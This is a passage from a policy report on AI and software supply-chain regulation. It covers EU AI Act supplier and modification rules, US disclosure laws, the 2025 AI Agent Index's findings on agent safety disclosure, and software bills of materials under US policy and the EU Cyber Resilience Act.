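| Article 13 instructions | Deployers | Not listed | Not listed |

### What suppliers owe the company that builds the system

The provider of a high-risk system may be unable to describe parts that it did not make. *Article 25* of the EU AI Act therefore requires the provider and each supplier of a model, tool, service or component to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The maker of a recruitment tool, for example, could use the agreement to require notice whenever a supplier changes a filter.

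The two companies work out the details themselves, although the AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for such contracts. A small provider may have little bargaining power with a large model maker. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, adds in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that real supply chains are often more complex and change faster than the roles in the Act suggest.

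Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components do not need such agreements, unless they supply a general-purpose model. The exemption is reasonable because a volunteer cannot negotiate with every company that downloads a package. But it would probably cover LiteLLM's open-source gateway, one of the components that attackers compromised in 2026. A provider using the gateway would have no right under this rule to ask how LiteLLM secured its releases, although the provider would still be responsible for its own system's cybersecurity.

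A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system without altering the software it bought. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a company that licenses a general chat system, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs through a prompt template, and gets back a ranked shortlist. Because the company has given the system a high-risk purpose, it takes on the provider's duties for that system, but it does not become the provider of the underlying model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, even companies that fine-tune a model do not automatically take on all of the model maker's duties.

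The original provider of the chat system must then cooperate. Since July 2026, Article 25 has specified that this cooperation includes sharing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing, where relevant. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE points out that the rule on supplier agreements has no such exception, so a supplier that has forbidden high-risk use might still have to help if its system became a component of a high-risk product.

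CERRE also found little in the Act about companies notifying one another of changes. A company that modifies a system appears to have no direct duty to tell the original provider. Unless a contract requires such notice, a failure caused by two companies' changes could be even harder to trace than the Claude Code faults, which all arose within one company.

### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, EUR-Lex, 2026). The amendment took effect six days earlier, on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case (*EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

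*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new dates. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product safety laws in Annex I.

Article 53 has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, so in practice the EU has regulated models first. Makers of recruitment tools have 28 months longer than makers of new models to prepare their documentation.

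### When a changed component requires a new assessment

Under Article 3, a change to a system already on the market or in service is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in its original assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, has a similar definition.

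A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. According to CERRE, the EU's general guidance on product rules allows a provider to skip tests of anything the change did not affect. If another company makes the modification, that company becomes the provider.

The definition applies regardless of which component has changed. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may require reassessment, but it does not mention prompts or filters.

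CERRE shows how uncertain the results can be with a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs:

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the tool to assess staff for promotion, adds their performance reviews, and analyses applicants' videos | Probably, unless the original assessment covered this |
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | Unclear, because the tool affects more people but works in the same way |
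| The retailer retrains the model on recent applications | Unclear, because accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off in the settings | Unclear, because the risks may change even though the code does not |
| The vendor installs a newer base model that significantly changes accuracy | Depends on whether the original assessment anticipated it |

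A provider can reduce the number of reassessments by planning for many kinds of change from the start. This is useful if the provider tests the whole range of planned changes. But a provider that describes a broad range and tests only one version could later make large changes without a reassessment. Under a separate rule, changes to systems that continue to learn after launch do not require reassessment if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

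CERRE proposes that the Commission's guidance list the kinds of change that might affect compliance. Its proposed list includes new tools and data sources, orchestration software for agents, revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities, and changes to filters and their thresholds. CERRE's members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave support or input to the series in which the proposal appeared. Their commercial interests might help explain why CERRE advises keeping routine updates out of the procedure, but not why it includes prompts and filters, which could mean more work for them.

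Even with such a list, a provider would have to know a change's effect before classifying it. A small prompt edit can do unexpected harm, as Claude Code's word limit did, so the provider of a high-risk system could in good faith misclassify such an edit as routine.

Taken literally, the definition could also cover an attack. If a recruitment tool installed a malicious version of LiteLLM, the change would be unplanned and would probably breach the cybersecurity requirements. The sensible response would be to remove the malware, replace the stolen keys and check for damage, rather than assess the infected version.

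Many small changes could add up to a large one even if none was substantial. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reassessments to catch this, though it acknowledges that they would raise providers' costs.

Systems that depend on one another are harder to deal with. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery, a second uses that score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide when to warn staff about a patient's condition. The vendor of the first system updates it as planned. The update makes it more accurate for elderly patients but also changes what its scores mean, so the warning system may now perform worse without being changed itself. The risk to patients may have increased even though no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

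The Commission's draft guidelines address part of this problem. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they extend the high-risk classification to connected and agentic systems that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. A company would therefore not avoid the rules by splitting a recruitment tool into several agents. But this classification does not determine which company must retest the systems after one of them changes.

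### American rules on models and government purchases

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, regulates developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When developers release a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one, they must publish a report that covers its intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks.

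SB 53 requires those developers to describe their measures for reducing catastrophic risk. These could include filters, but the law does not specifically require a description of filters or system prompts. It also does not apply to an insurer that writes its own prompt for someone else's model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also regulates developers of the largest models and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires ordinary operators to report changes to the components around a model.

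M-26-04, a December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, comes closer to doing so because it concerns the language models that federal agencies buy. It implements an executive order against ideological bias in AI. At a minimum, agencies must obtain an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to give feedback. A vendor could meet the card requirement with a model card that does not cover the rest of the product.

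The executive order lets vendors show transparency by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents, so they are not generally required to disclose the prompt. The memorandum allows agencies to ask for more detail, including what a vendor changed in a model it did not develop. An agency could use this to learn about added filters or instructions. But the answers would go to the agency, and it would ask mainly about political bias, so it might not learn whether a tool could leak data.

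### What the makers of 30 agents publish

Because these laws make few component details public, outsiders depend mostly on what companies choose to publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what companies disclose about 30 agents, using public information up to 31 December 2025.

The 30 agents were selected from 95 candidates because they were widely used or commercially important and could carry out several steps on their own, use tools and change things outside the conversation. Twelve were chat products with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five were agents that operate a browser, phone or computer, such as Perplexity's Comet. The other 13 were business platforms, such as HubSpot's Breeze, on which customers build agents for tasks like sales and support.

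Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all. At least one other researcher checked each entry, and the companies had four weeks to submit corrections. Only four companies or product teams gave substantive comments.

The researchers found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or 17%. Information was much scarcer for the eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact:

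| Type of agent | Safety fields | No public information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat products | 96 | 42 | 44% |
| Browser and device agents | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Business platforms | 104 | 69 | 66% |
| All | 240 | 135 | 56% |

If the 227 empty fields include the 135 empty safety fields, only 92 of the other 1,110 fields were empty, or about 8%. The companies published plenty about their products but much less about safety.

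Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about third-party testing. Nine had published scores on capability benchmarks. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Moonshot AI's and Manus's agents each had information in one.

Four of the 30 agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One passage in the paper lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, but the introduction gives the number as four, and two later passages list all four. Even by the higher count, 26 agents had no card describing tests of the agent itself.

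Business platforms often published information security certificates instead. HubSpot, for example, reported that a security firm had tested whether attackers could break into Breeze, but Staufer and colleagues found no published methods or results. Such a test does not show whether an agent follows harmful instructions or gives customers false information.

### Who controls which part of an agent

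Companies may publish little about their agents partly because no single company controls the whole product. Staufer and colleagues compare three arrangements, including those behind ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's Comet. OpenAI makes ChatGPT Agent's model and orchestration software and can observe how people use the product, so it can test the model and software together. Comet runs inside Perplexity's own browser, which gives the company direct access to the environment where the agent works. But outside tools and websites can change without either company's approval.

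HubSpot has less control over an agent built on Breeze. OpenAI supplies the models. HubSpot automatically selects among them and provides the orchestration software. The customer fills in prompt templates, chooses permissions and decides which events start the agent. Because HubSpot cannot anticipate every use and the customer cannot inspect the model, a full test would need information from all three companies.

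Suppose a retailer uses such a platform to build an agent that answers complaints and issues refunds. The model maker could measure how often the model follows malicious instructions. The platform's maker could check whether the software enforces a refund limit. Only the retailer would know that it had set the limit to £5,000 and connected the agent to an old returns policy. Even if each company published a favourable report on its own part, the agent could issue refunds that the retailer never meant to allow.

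Adding tools increases the number of possible configurations. Twenty of the 30 agents could connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and nine let users choose models from different providers. A company can test its standard configuration, but the results may not apply after a customer changes the model or connects a new MCP server.

### What the empty fields can and cannot show

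An empty field in the index means only that the researchers found no public information. The company may still have done testing and shared the reports with business customers under confidentiality agreements. The researchers may also have missed some pages, including material in languages other than the two they searched, English and Mandarin.

The researchers who compiled the index did not test the agents, so the number of completed fields does not show how safe an agent is. The eight fields also differ in importance. A company's programme to reward people who report security flaws is useful, but it does not replace test results.

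The index covers only the agents, not their underlying models, so an agent could have many empty fields even if it used a thoroughly tested Claude or GPT model. The index is a good measure of what agent makers publish, but a poor measure of how well anyone understands the models.

The sample favours prominent products and large companies. It excludes specialised agents, such as the home insurer's claims assistant, and agents that companies use only internally. Smaller companies might publish less because they have fewer staff, though this can't be confirmed from the index. The results are almost a year old, so some companies may have published more since.

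### The case for regulating models first

Nearly all the indexed agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Only the large American model companies and Chinese developers run their own. If an evaluator finds a dangerous weakness in one of these three families, the model maker can fix it for many products at once. Staufer and colleagues accept that this concentration could simplify evaluation, because experts can focus on a few models.

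Regulators also have few experts, and testing whether a model can help with biological weapons takes specialised knowledge. Having every retailer and insurer repeat that work would be wasteful. Model makers, unlike their customers, can inspect the training data and retrain the model. They may also run filters on their servers that protect many customers, as OpenAI does for some biology requests. Closely supervising a few companies could therefore cover some components as well as models.

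The argument is strongest for dangerous abilities that come mainly from the model, and much weaker for failures that depend on a customer's documents, instructions or permissions. Supervising the model maker would not have revealed the postmark-mcp package that copied emails, and it would not find an outdated returns policy in the retailer's refund agent.

The number of model families is also a poor guide to the number of systems that need checking, because thousands of businesses could build different agents on one platform and one model. The concentration may be lower outside the index, which selected for prominent products.

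Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model may give regulators and buyers false assurance. The retrieval experiments support this concern. For most of the 30 agents, empty fields in the index prevent outsiders from checking whether the agent is less safe than its model, so the index does not show whether this is common among commercial agents.

Testing every configuration of every agent would be impossible, so starting with models makes sense when experts are scarce. But a regulator could supervise the three main model makers closely and still ask other companies for evidence that is easier to produce. A platform could publish tests of its standard configuration and state which settings customers can change. The retailer could keep a dated record of its prompt, documents and tools, and test the refund limit whenever it changed one of them.

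## Software bills of materials in the United States, 2021 to 2026

Companies that run ordinary software often don't know everything it contains. Since 2021, the US government has encouraged suppliers to list their software's components in a software bill of materials (SBOM). It has never required SBOMs for software in general, or even for all the software that federal agencies buy, but Congress passed a law requiring them for medical devices.

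### An executive order after SolarWinds

In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program from SolarWinds that many federal agencies used. They had access to SolarWinds' systems for about 14 months, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021 (Federal Register, 2021). It directed NIST, the US standards agency, to issue guidance on secure software, which had to cover giving buyers a software bill of materials (SBOM) for each product. The order also gave the Department of Commerce 60 days to publish the minimum contents of an SBOM.

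An SBOM would probably not have exposed the SolarWinds attack. The malicious code was in SolarWinds' own program, and the company had signed the updates, so the list would have shown a genuine product from its real maker. The same is true of LiteLLM 1.107.0, the signed malicious release of October 2026. That attack was separate from the one in March. SBOMs are more useful when someone finds a flaw in a component that customers don't know they have.

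The Department of Commerce's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) came out on 12 July and set seven basic fields. Suppose the home insurer had bought a program that stores its claims records. The supplier's SBOM might have included this entry:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Supplier name | Apache Software Foundation |
| Component name | log4j-core |
| Version | 2.14.1 |
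| Other unique identifiers | `pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1` |
| Dependency relationship | Included in Claims Records 5.2 |
| Author of the SBOM data | The supplier of Claims Records |
| Timestamp | 15 November 2021, 09:00 UTC |

A real SBOM would contain an entry like this for each listed component, in a standard format such as SPDX or CycloneDX, so that a program could search all the entries at once.

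### Matching the entry to Log4Shell

Log4j is a free package that Java programs use to record their activity. In December 2021, a serious flaw in it, known as Log4Shell, became public. Log4j treated some of the text it recorded as instructions to look up data on another server. An attacker could make a program fetch and run harmful code by, for example, typing such text into a web form.

An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately on 24 November. It became public on 9 December, and the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j, released a fix the next day. The flaw received a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that the internet company Cloudflare was observing 400 attempts a second to exploit it five days after the disclosure.

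With the SBOM above, the insurer could have checked for the flaw in three steps:

1. Its software compares the component's identifier with the package in the public vulnerability notice, CVE-2021-44228. Both refer to log4j-core.
2. It compares the versions. The flaw entered Log4j in version 2.0-beta9, and the first fix was version 2.15.0, so version 2.14.1 is vulnerable.
3. It follows the dependency relationship and finds that the vulnerable copy is in Claims Records 5.2.

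A match does not prove that attackers can exploit the flaw in that product. The Department of Commerce cited supplier data suggesting that a relatively small percentage of vulnerable components affect security where the software is used. For instance, the program may never run the vulnerable code, or other protections may block the attack.

A supplier can tell customers this in a machine-readable statement called a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange). If the supplier of Claims Records had removed JndiLookup.class, the file containing the vulnerable code, before shipping the program, it could have issued a VEX listing Claims Records 5.2 and CVE-2021-44228 with the status "not affected" and the explanation that the file was missing. The insurer's software could then have dismissed the alarm, although the insurer would have been relying on the supplier's judgement.

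That statement would have covered only one flaw, and researchers soon found others. The first fix was itself vulnerable to the next flaw on this list:

| Public in December 2021 | Flaw | What an attacker could do | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December | CVE-2021-44228 | Run code | 2.15.0 |
| 14 December | CVE-2021-45046 | Run code | 2.16.0 |
| 18 December | CVE-2021-45105 | Disrupt the service | 2.17.0 |
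| 28 December | CVE-2021-44832 | Run code after changing a configuration file | 2.17.1 |

A software bill of materials (SBOM) can speed up each new search for vulnerable components because the company doesn't need to inspect its programs again. The Department of Commerce recommended keeping vulnerability data separate from the SBOM, since the components of a given version stay the same while researchers keep finding new flaws in them.

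### Little evidence of benefit from Log4Shell

Many organisations struggled to find Log4j in their software because developers had built it into thousands of other packages and Apache had no list of users. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that one federal department spent 33,000 hours responding to the vulnerability.

SBOMs should have helped with this search, but the Board found no evidence that they did. It spoke with groups representing organisations that used SBOMs, and none reported using them to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. The Board pointed to inconsistent field descriptions, missing version numbers and a lack of automation.

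The Log4j vulnerability was an early test of the minimum elements, which were only five months old. They were too weak to ensure that suppliers disclosed a component like Log4j. A supplier was supposed to list indirect dependencies, but could meet the minimum by listing only the top-level components, with enough detail for customers to trace the rest. Log4j was often several levels down, so an SBOM could have omitted it and still met the minimum, provided the supplier disclosed that the list was incomplete.

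The Board found that the organisations that responded best knew where they used Log4j. This supports the idea behind SBOMs, but those organisations also had established emergency procedures and more technical resources. Their better results may have had little to do with component lists.

It is also hard to estimate how much work an SBOM would have saved, because the 33,000 hours covered the department's whole response. An SBOM mainly shortens the search for affected products, and someone still has to test and install the updates. A better measure would be how long organisations with and without SBOMs take to find affected products after the next major flaw.

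It is also unclear how many attacks faster searches would have prevented. By July 2022, the Board had not learned of any significant attacks through Log4j on critical infrastructure, but many organisations did not collect or report this information. The Board still recommended that developers supply SBOMs and expected that better tools would make them more useful.

### What federal agencies had to request

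In September 2022, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain*, a memorandum known as M-22-18. It required agencies to obtain a self-attestation, a supplier's own statement that it followed NIST's security practices, before using new software or major new versions. A supplier that could not attest to every practice could explain how it was reducing the risks and plan improvements.

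M-22-18 let agencies require an SBOM depending on how critical the software was. If no agency asked for one, a supplier could comply with the memorandum without producing an SBOM.

M-22-18 gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 120 days to prepare a standard attestation form. OMB and CISA released the form in March 2024, 18 months after the memorandum, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington.

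OMB rescinded M-22-18 and a companion memorandum, M-23-16, on 23 January 2026. In M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), OMB director Russell Vought called the earlier process "unproven and burdensome". He argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and neglected insecure hardware. Each agency now sets its own requirements based on its risks.

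| Subject | M-22-18 (2022) | M-26-05 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's attestation | Required | Optional |
| SBOM | Agency may require one | Agency may require one on request, through a contract |
| Agency's own inventory | Software | Software and hardware |
| SBOM for a cloud platform | No separate rule | Should describe the running production environment |

The biggest change was to attestations, because agencies could already choose whether to ask for SBOMs. OMB gave no figures for the cost of the old process or its effect on security. The Log4Shell review supports the claim that the benefits of SBOMs were unproven in 2022, but it does not show that SBOMs failed, and it did not assess the attestations.

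Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, a law firm's summary, says that suppliers can no longer rely on a single federal standard. They may now have to follow different rules for different agencies. This could reduce paperwork for suppliers whose customers ask for little, and increase it for those whose customers each ask for something different.

The cloud rule in the table comes from a footnote in M-26-05 and is particularly relevant to AI products. A list based on a supplier's source code would be misleading if the code specified a safe version of LiteLLM but the live servers ran another. If an agency follows the footnote, its contract will entitle it to a list, on request, of what the live servers are running.

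### A stronger rule for medical devices

In December 2022, Congress set stricter rules for medical devices by adding section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. A manufacturer that applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to market such a device must include an SBOM listing its commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components. It must also have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale.

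The FDA can refuse an application that lacks the SBOM. Until October 2023, it generally did not refuse applications for this reason alone, to give manufacturers time to prepare. Since then, a manufacturer without an SBOM has risked being unable to sell its device in the United States. A software company that declined to give a federal agency an SBOM might lose a contract but could still sell to other customers.

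The FDA's power gives manufacturers a strong reason to submit an SBOM, but it does not ensure that the list is accurate or that hospitals use it. Manufacturers have to provide the SBOM only in applications to the FDA, so a hospital may need a contract to get a copy. Older devices are exempt until the manufacturer submits a new application, although they may contain the most outdated software.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's Log4Shell review is not much help in judging this law because Congress passed the law later. The board also acknowledged that it had not reached every sector and that medical device makers might have had different experiences.

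A similar law for AI products could make companies produce component lists, but the lists' usefulness would depend on how the law defined a component. For example, section 524B requires a company that sells connected AI software for reading X-rays to list its software packages, but does not specifically require it to list the instructions it gives a language model or the documents the model retrieves.

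### Stricter minimum elements in 2026

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* replaced the 2021 version on 29 July 2026. CISA wrote it with 17 American and foreign partner organisations. It creates no new legal duties, but buyers can ask for SBOMs that meet it. Several of the changes would have helped with the supply-chain attacks on AI tools.

An SBOM should now list every component of the software, including all indirect dependencies. CISA wants customers to be able to conclude that a new flaw in a component does not affect them if that component is missing from their SBOM, which only works if the list is complete. A complete list would have been valuable in March 2026 to developers who received the malicious LiteLLM versions through another package.

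CISA also replaced the "supplier name" field with "component producer", because suppliers had been unsure whether to name a program's maker or its distributor. The new field should help distinguish components that have the same name. In the postmark-mcp case, an accurate entry would have listed the developer "phanpak" as the producer, but an SBOM author who assumed the package was genuine could still have entered "Postmark".

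Another new field contains a hash, the kind of digital fingerprint that could have identified the exact LiteLLM image an operator used.

If a required detail is missing from an SBOM, its author should now state whether they don't know it or are withholding it. If the insurer's claims assistant uses a remote MCP server whose operator does not report a version number, the insurer would mark the version as unknown. If the operator wrote its own SBOM and kept the number secret, it would mark the number as withheld. The insurer could then ask for it, and could treat the SBOM as incomplete if the missing information was essential.

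This distinction would also be useful for AI filters, since an operator may have good reason to hide a threshold from attackers. Marking the threshold as withheld would at least show customers that the operator knows the setting. But CISA's rule covers only the fields in an SBOM, which do not include a filter's threshold.

Each new version or update should have its own SBOM, as in 2021. The author should also issue a revised SBOM after finding an error, and a new field for the SBOM's own version makes these revisions easier to track. The insurer would then have a list for every build, which it would need after an attack. But if the insurer stored its system prompt in a database, its product team could change the assistant's behaviour without releasing new software, and the rule would probably not require a new SBOM.

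The author should sign the SBOM digitally so that recipients can check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since. A signature does not show that the list is correct. CISA suggests that recipients use other tools to look for missing components, but the minimum elements do not cover methods for checking accuracy.

The most important exception for AI products is that an SBOM may leave out files that are not code, although it may include those relevant to security, such as configuration files. A supplier could therefore meet the minimum without listing its system prompt or retrieved documents. It might also be free to omit an MCP server that appears only in a configuration file, at least if it did not count the server as part of its software.

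This exception is reasonable for ordinary software, where listing every image and help page would make the SBOM longer without helping anyone find vulnerable code. But in an AI product, a text file can be as important as a program. Grok's failure in May 2025 began with an edit to its prompt, so a list of code packages could have been the same before and after the edit.

### Cloud services and AI

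An SBOM is harder to use for cloud software because the supplier can update it many times a day. In 2021, the Department of Commerce recommended that cloud providers simply confirm that they kept an SBOM internally and could act on it. It also suggested that agencies might want to know whether a provider had used a particular component in the past. After the March attack, an insurer with a hosted assistant could have asked its provider whether it had used LiteLLM.

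CISA now applies the minimum elements to cloud software too, but it has not settled how often suppliers should deliver SBOMs. Sending a new list after every change could overwhelm suppliers and customers. As one solution, CISA suggests that suppliers provide snapshots through an API, so that customers' software can collect them automatically. Suppliers would also need to keep earlier snapshots for investigations.

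The minimum elements also apply to AI software. CISA acknowledges that AI systems may have components the minimum elements do not capture, and that information in model cards and data cards could be useful. It added no fields for AI but referred readers to guidance it had published with its G7 partners in May 2026.

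## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and the accuracy of component lists

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require SBOMs for most software and connected hardware sold in the EU. The United States has made them compulsory for far less software. But many AI services will fall outside the EU law. Researchers have also found that popular SBOM tools often produce very different component lists from the same code.

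### What manufacturers must do

The Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that can connect to a device or network. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, the company that develops a product or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*, a guide by the law firm CMS, lists several exemptions, including non-commercial open-source software, and medical devices and aviation software, which have their own rules.

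ENISA's *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, summarises the SBOM duties. A manufacturer must:

- list at least the product's top-level dependencies, the packages that it uses directly;
- write the list in a common machine-readable format;
- keep it up to date throughout the product's life;
- use it to identify and record vulnerabilities;
- include it in the product's technical documentation and show it to market surveillance authorities on request.

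The manufacturer does not have to publish the SBOM, so a customer who wants one may have to negotiate for it.

The Act also requires less than CISA's 2026 minimum elements, which include indirect dependencies. An SBOM limited to top-level dependencies would not have shown LiteLLM to the developers who received it through another package in March 2026.

The SBOM duty starts on 11 December 2027, the date that the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline gives for full application. Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has 24 hours to warn the authorities and 72 hours to give them more detail. Its final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix becomes available. A manufacturer has to report a vulnerability in another company's component only if attackers have exploited it in the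 manufacturer's own product, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance*.

During those 15 months, the Act requires manufacturers to report exploited vulnerabilities quickly but not to keep the component lists that would help to find them. The second attack on LiteLLM, on 21 October 2026, fell in this period. According to *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security firm SCHUTZWERK, the 24 hours begin only once an initial assessment has made the manufacturer reasonably certain of the problem. A company that needed a week to discover LiteLLM in its product could therefore report a week later than one with a good SBOM.

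### Whether a hosted model is part of the product

On 27 July 2026, the European Commission published guidance on which products the Act covers. The guidance is not legally binding, but cyberresilienceact.eu expects the authorities to use it as their reference point (*On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026).

The guidance distinguishes software that runs on the user's side from software the user only reaches remotely. Addleshaw Goddard reports that an app installed on a phone is a product, while a web application used only through a browser is not, unless it supports the functions of another product. The home insurer's customers reach its claims assistant through a website, so the Act would probably not require an SBOM for it. CMS adds that a claims-management program an insurer builds for internal use is also exempt, because the insurer never puts it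 on the market.

The result changes if the insurer builds the same assistant into a phone app. The app is a product. Software on a remote server counts as part of it if the app needs that software for one of its functions and the manufacturer developed the software or was responsible for its development. The insurer's orchestration layer meets both conditions. A GPT or Claude model on its developer's servers fails the second, because the insurer only licenses it.

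Under the European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026, a manufacturer should treat such a service like a third-party component, assess the risks and check the supplier's security. The draft gives the example of a bank whose app contains a support chat that another company built and runs. The chat is not part of the bank's product, but the bank must consider whether an attacker could use it to impersonate the bank. The same would presumably apply to a hosted AI model. SCHUTZWERK's account of the final guidance describes the same approach to a third party's storage service.

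| Part of the assistant in the phone app | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| App on the customer's phone | Product |
| Orchestration software that the insurer wrote | Part of the product |
| LiteLLM, installed on the insurer's servers | Third-party component within the product |
| Model on its maker's servers | Outside the product, but the insurer must assess the risks |
| System prompt and policy documents | Unclear |

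Prompts and documents are hard to classify under the Act, which defines software as computer code and a component as software or hardware, according to the copy of its text on cyberresilienceact.eu. A system prompt is ordinary language, so a manufacturer could reasonably leave it out of the SBOM.

The hosted model might not appear in the SBOM either, since the list covers components included in the product. The European Commission's draft asked manufacturers to describe third-party cloud services elsewhere in the technical documentation, so an authority could learn that the app relied on one. But under the draft, a major change to such a service would not count as a substantial modification of the app, so if the model's maker replaced the model, the insurer would not need a new conformity assessment, though it might have to revise its own risk assessment. The draft only encouraged manufacturers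 to make sure their suppliers tell them about changes.

These boundaries could affect how companies design their products. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act the fine line between SaaS and digital products* (2026), published before the final guidance, observed that moving a feature from installed software to a purely remote service may reduce a company's exposure to the Act. The AI services that suppliers can change most easily may therefore be the least likely to need an SBOM.

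The law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the Commission may later explain how the Act fits with the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act concerns cybersecurity, so even for products it covers, it would not require the insurer to check whether a new prompt made the assistant give customers wrong information about their insurance.

### What companies produce and what they receive

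ENISA surveyed organisations about SBOMs at the end of 2025 and received 334 responses. Of the respondents, 78% had started to adopt SBOMs: 44% were piloting them or making limited use of them, 25% had adopted them broadly, and 9% had a mature, automated process. The Act seems to be one reason, since it had significantly accelerated spending on SBOM tools at 43% of the organisations and had a moderate influence at another 29%.

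The survey probably overstates adoption. More than 65% of respondents had over 250 employees, and more than 80% were companies that the Act directly affects. Organisations that already work with SBOMs are also more likely to answer a long questionnaire about them.

The results for small companies are particularly hard to interpret. About a quarter of the businesses in ENISA's two smallest size groups reported a mature process, compared with 6% of large organisations. The two groups made up only 16% of the sample, or about 53 respondents, but they would account for roughly 13 of the 30 or so organisations with a mature process. Providing SBOM tools or services was the second most common activity among the very smallest firms, so some of these respondents may sell SBOM software, and their answers are weak evidence about ordinary small software companies.

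Far fewer organisations receive SBOMs than produce them. When they buy off-the-shelf software, 39% never get an SBOM from the manufacturer, another 39% rarely do, and only 2% always do. The SBOMs they do receive are often too shallow. Of the respondents, 24% needed SBOMs that covered dependencies at full depth, but only 14% received them.

Smaller buyers, who have less influence over suppliers, may receive even fewer SBOMs. But only 10% of the organisations had made SBOMs mandatory in their supplier contracts. Suppliers also had about two years left before the legal duty began, and even then they would have to give the list to authorities rather than to every customer.

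Producing a complete list is difficult too. In the survey, 62% of respondents rated completeness as a considerable or extreme technical challenge. When ENISA asked what guidance would help, the most popular choice, at 31%, was a definition of a "good enough" SBOM.

### Different lists from the same code

Companies normally generate SBOMs with software, and three studies from 2026 tested how well this works.

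In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran six tools on 3,287 public C/C++, Java and Python repositories. They used the tools' October 2024 and October 2025 versions and generated 55,444 SBOMs.

The tools rarely listed the same packages for a project. Average agreement was between 7.84% and 12.77%, depending on the programming language. The tools identified packages with only mediocre accuracy and were much worse at details, with less than 20% accuracy for licences. A year of updates did not solve these problems. Updating a tool often changed its results, so a company could get a different SBOM for unchanged code.

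A component list can be accurate even when it has low agreement with other lists. If one tool lists 100 packages and another lists only 10 of them, they agree on 10% of the packages, but the longer list could be entirely correct. Researchers need a reliable reference to check whether it is.

Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, created new lockfiles for 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects and measured what share of the packages in them each tool listed. A lockfile records the exact version of every package that an installation selects, including indirect dependencies.

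| Tool | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |
| cdxgen | 98.72% to 99.91% | 99.34% to 100% |

Trivy is the same program through which attackers reached LiteLLM in March 2026. It can produce SBOMs as well as scan for vulnerabilities.

The choice of tool made a large difference for JavaScript and a much smaller one for Rust. Rust has a single package manager, while JavaScript projects use several, which record dependencies in different ways. The same tool could therefore give a manufacturer nearly complete lists for one product and poor lists for another.

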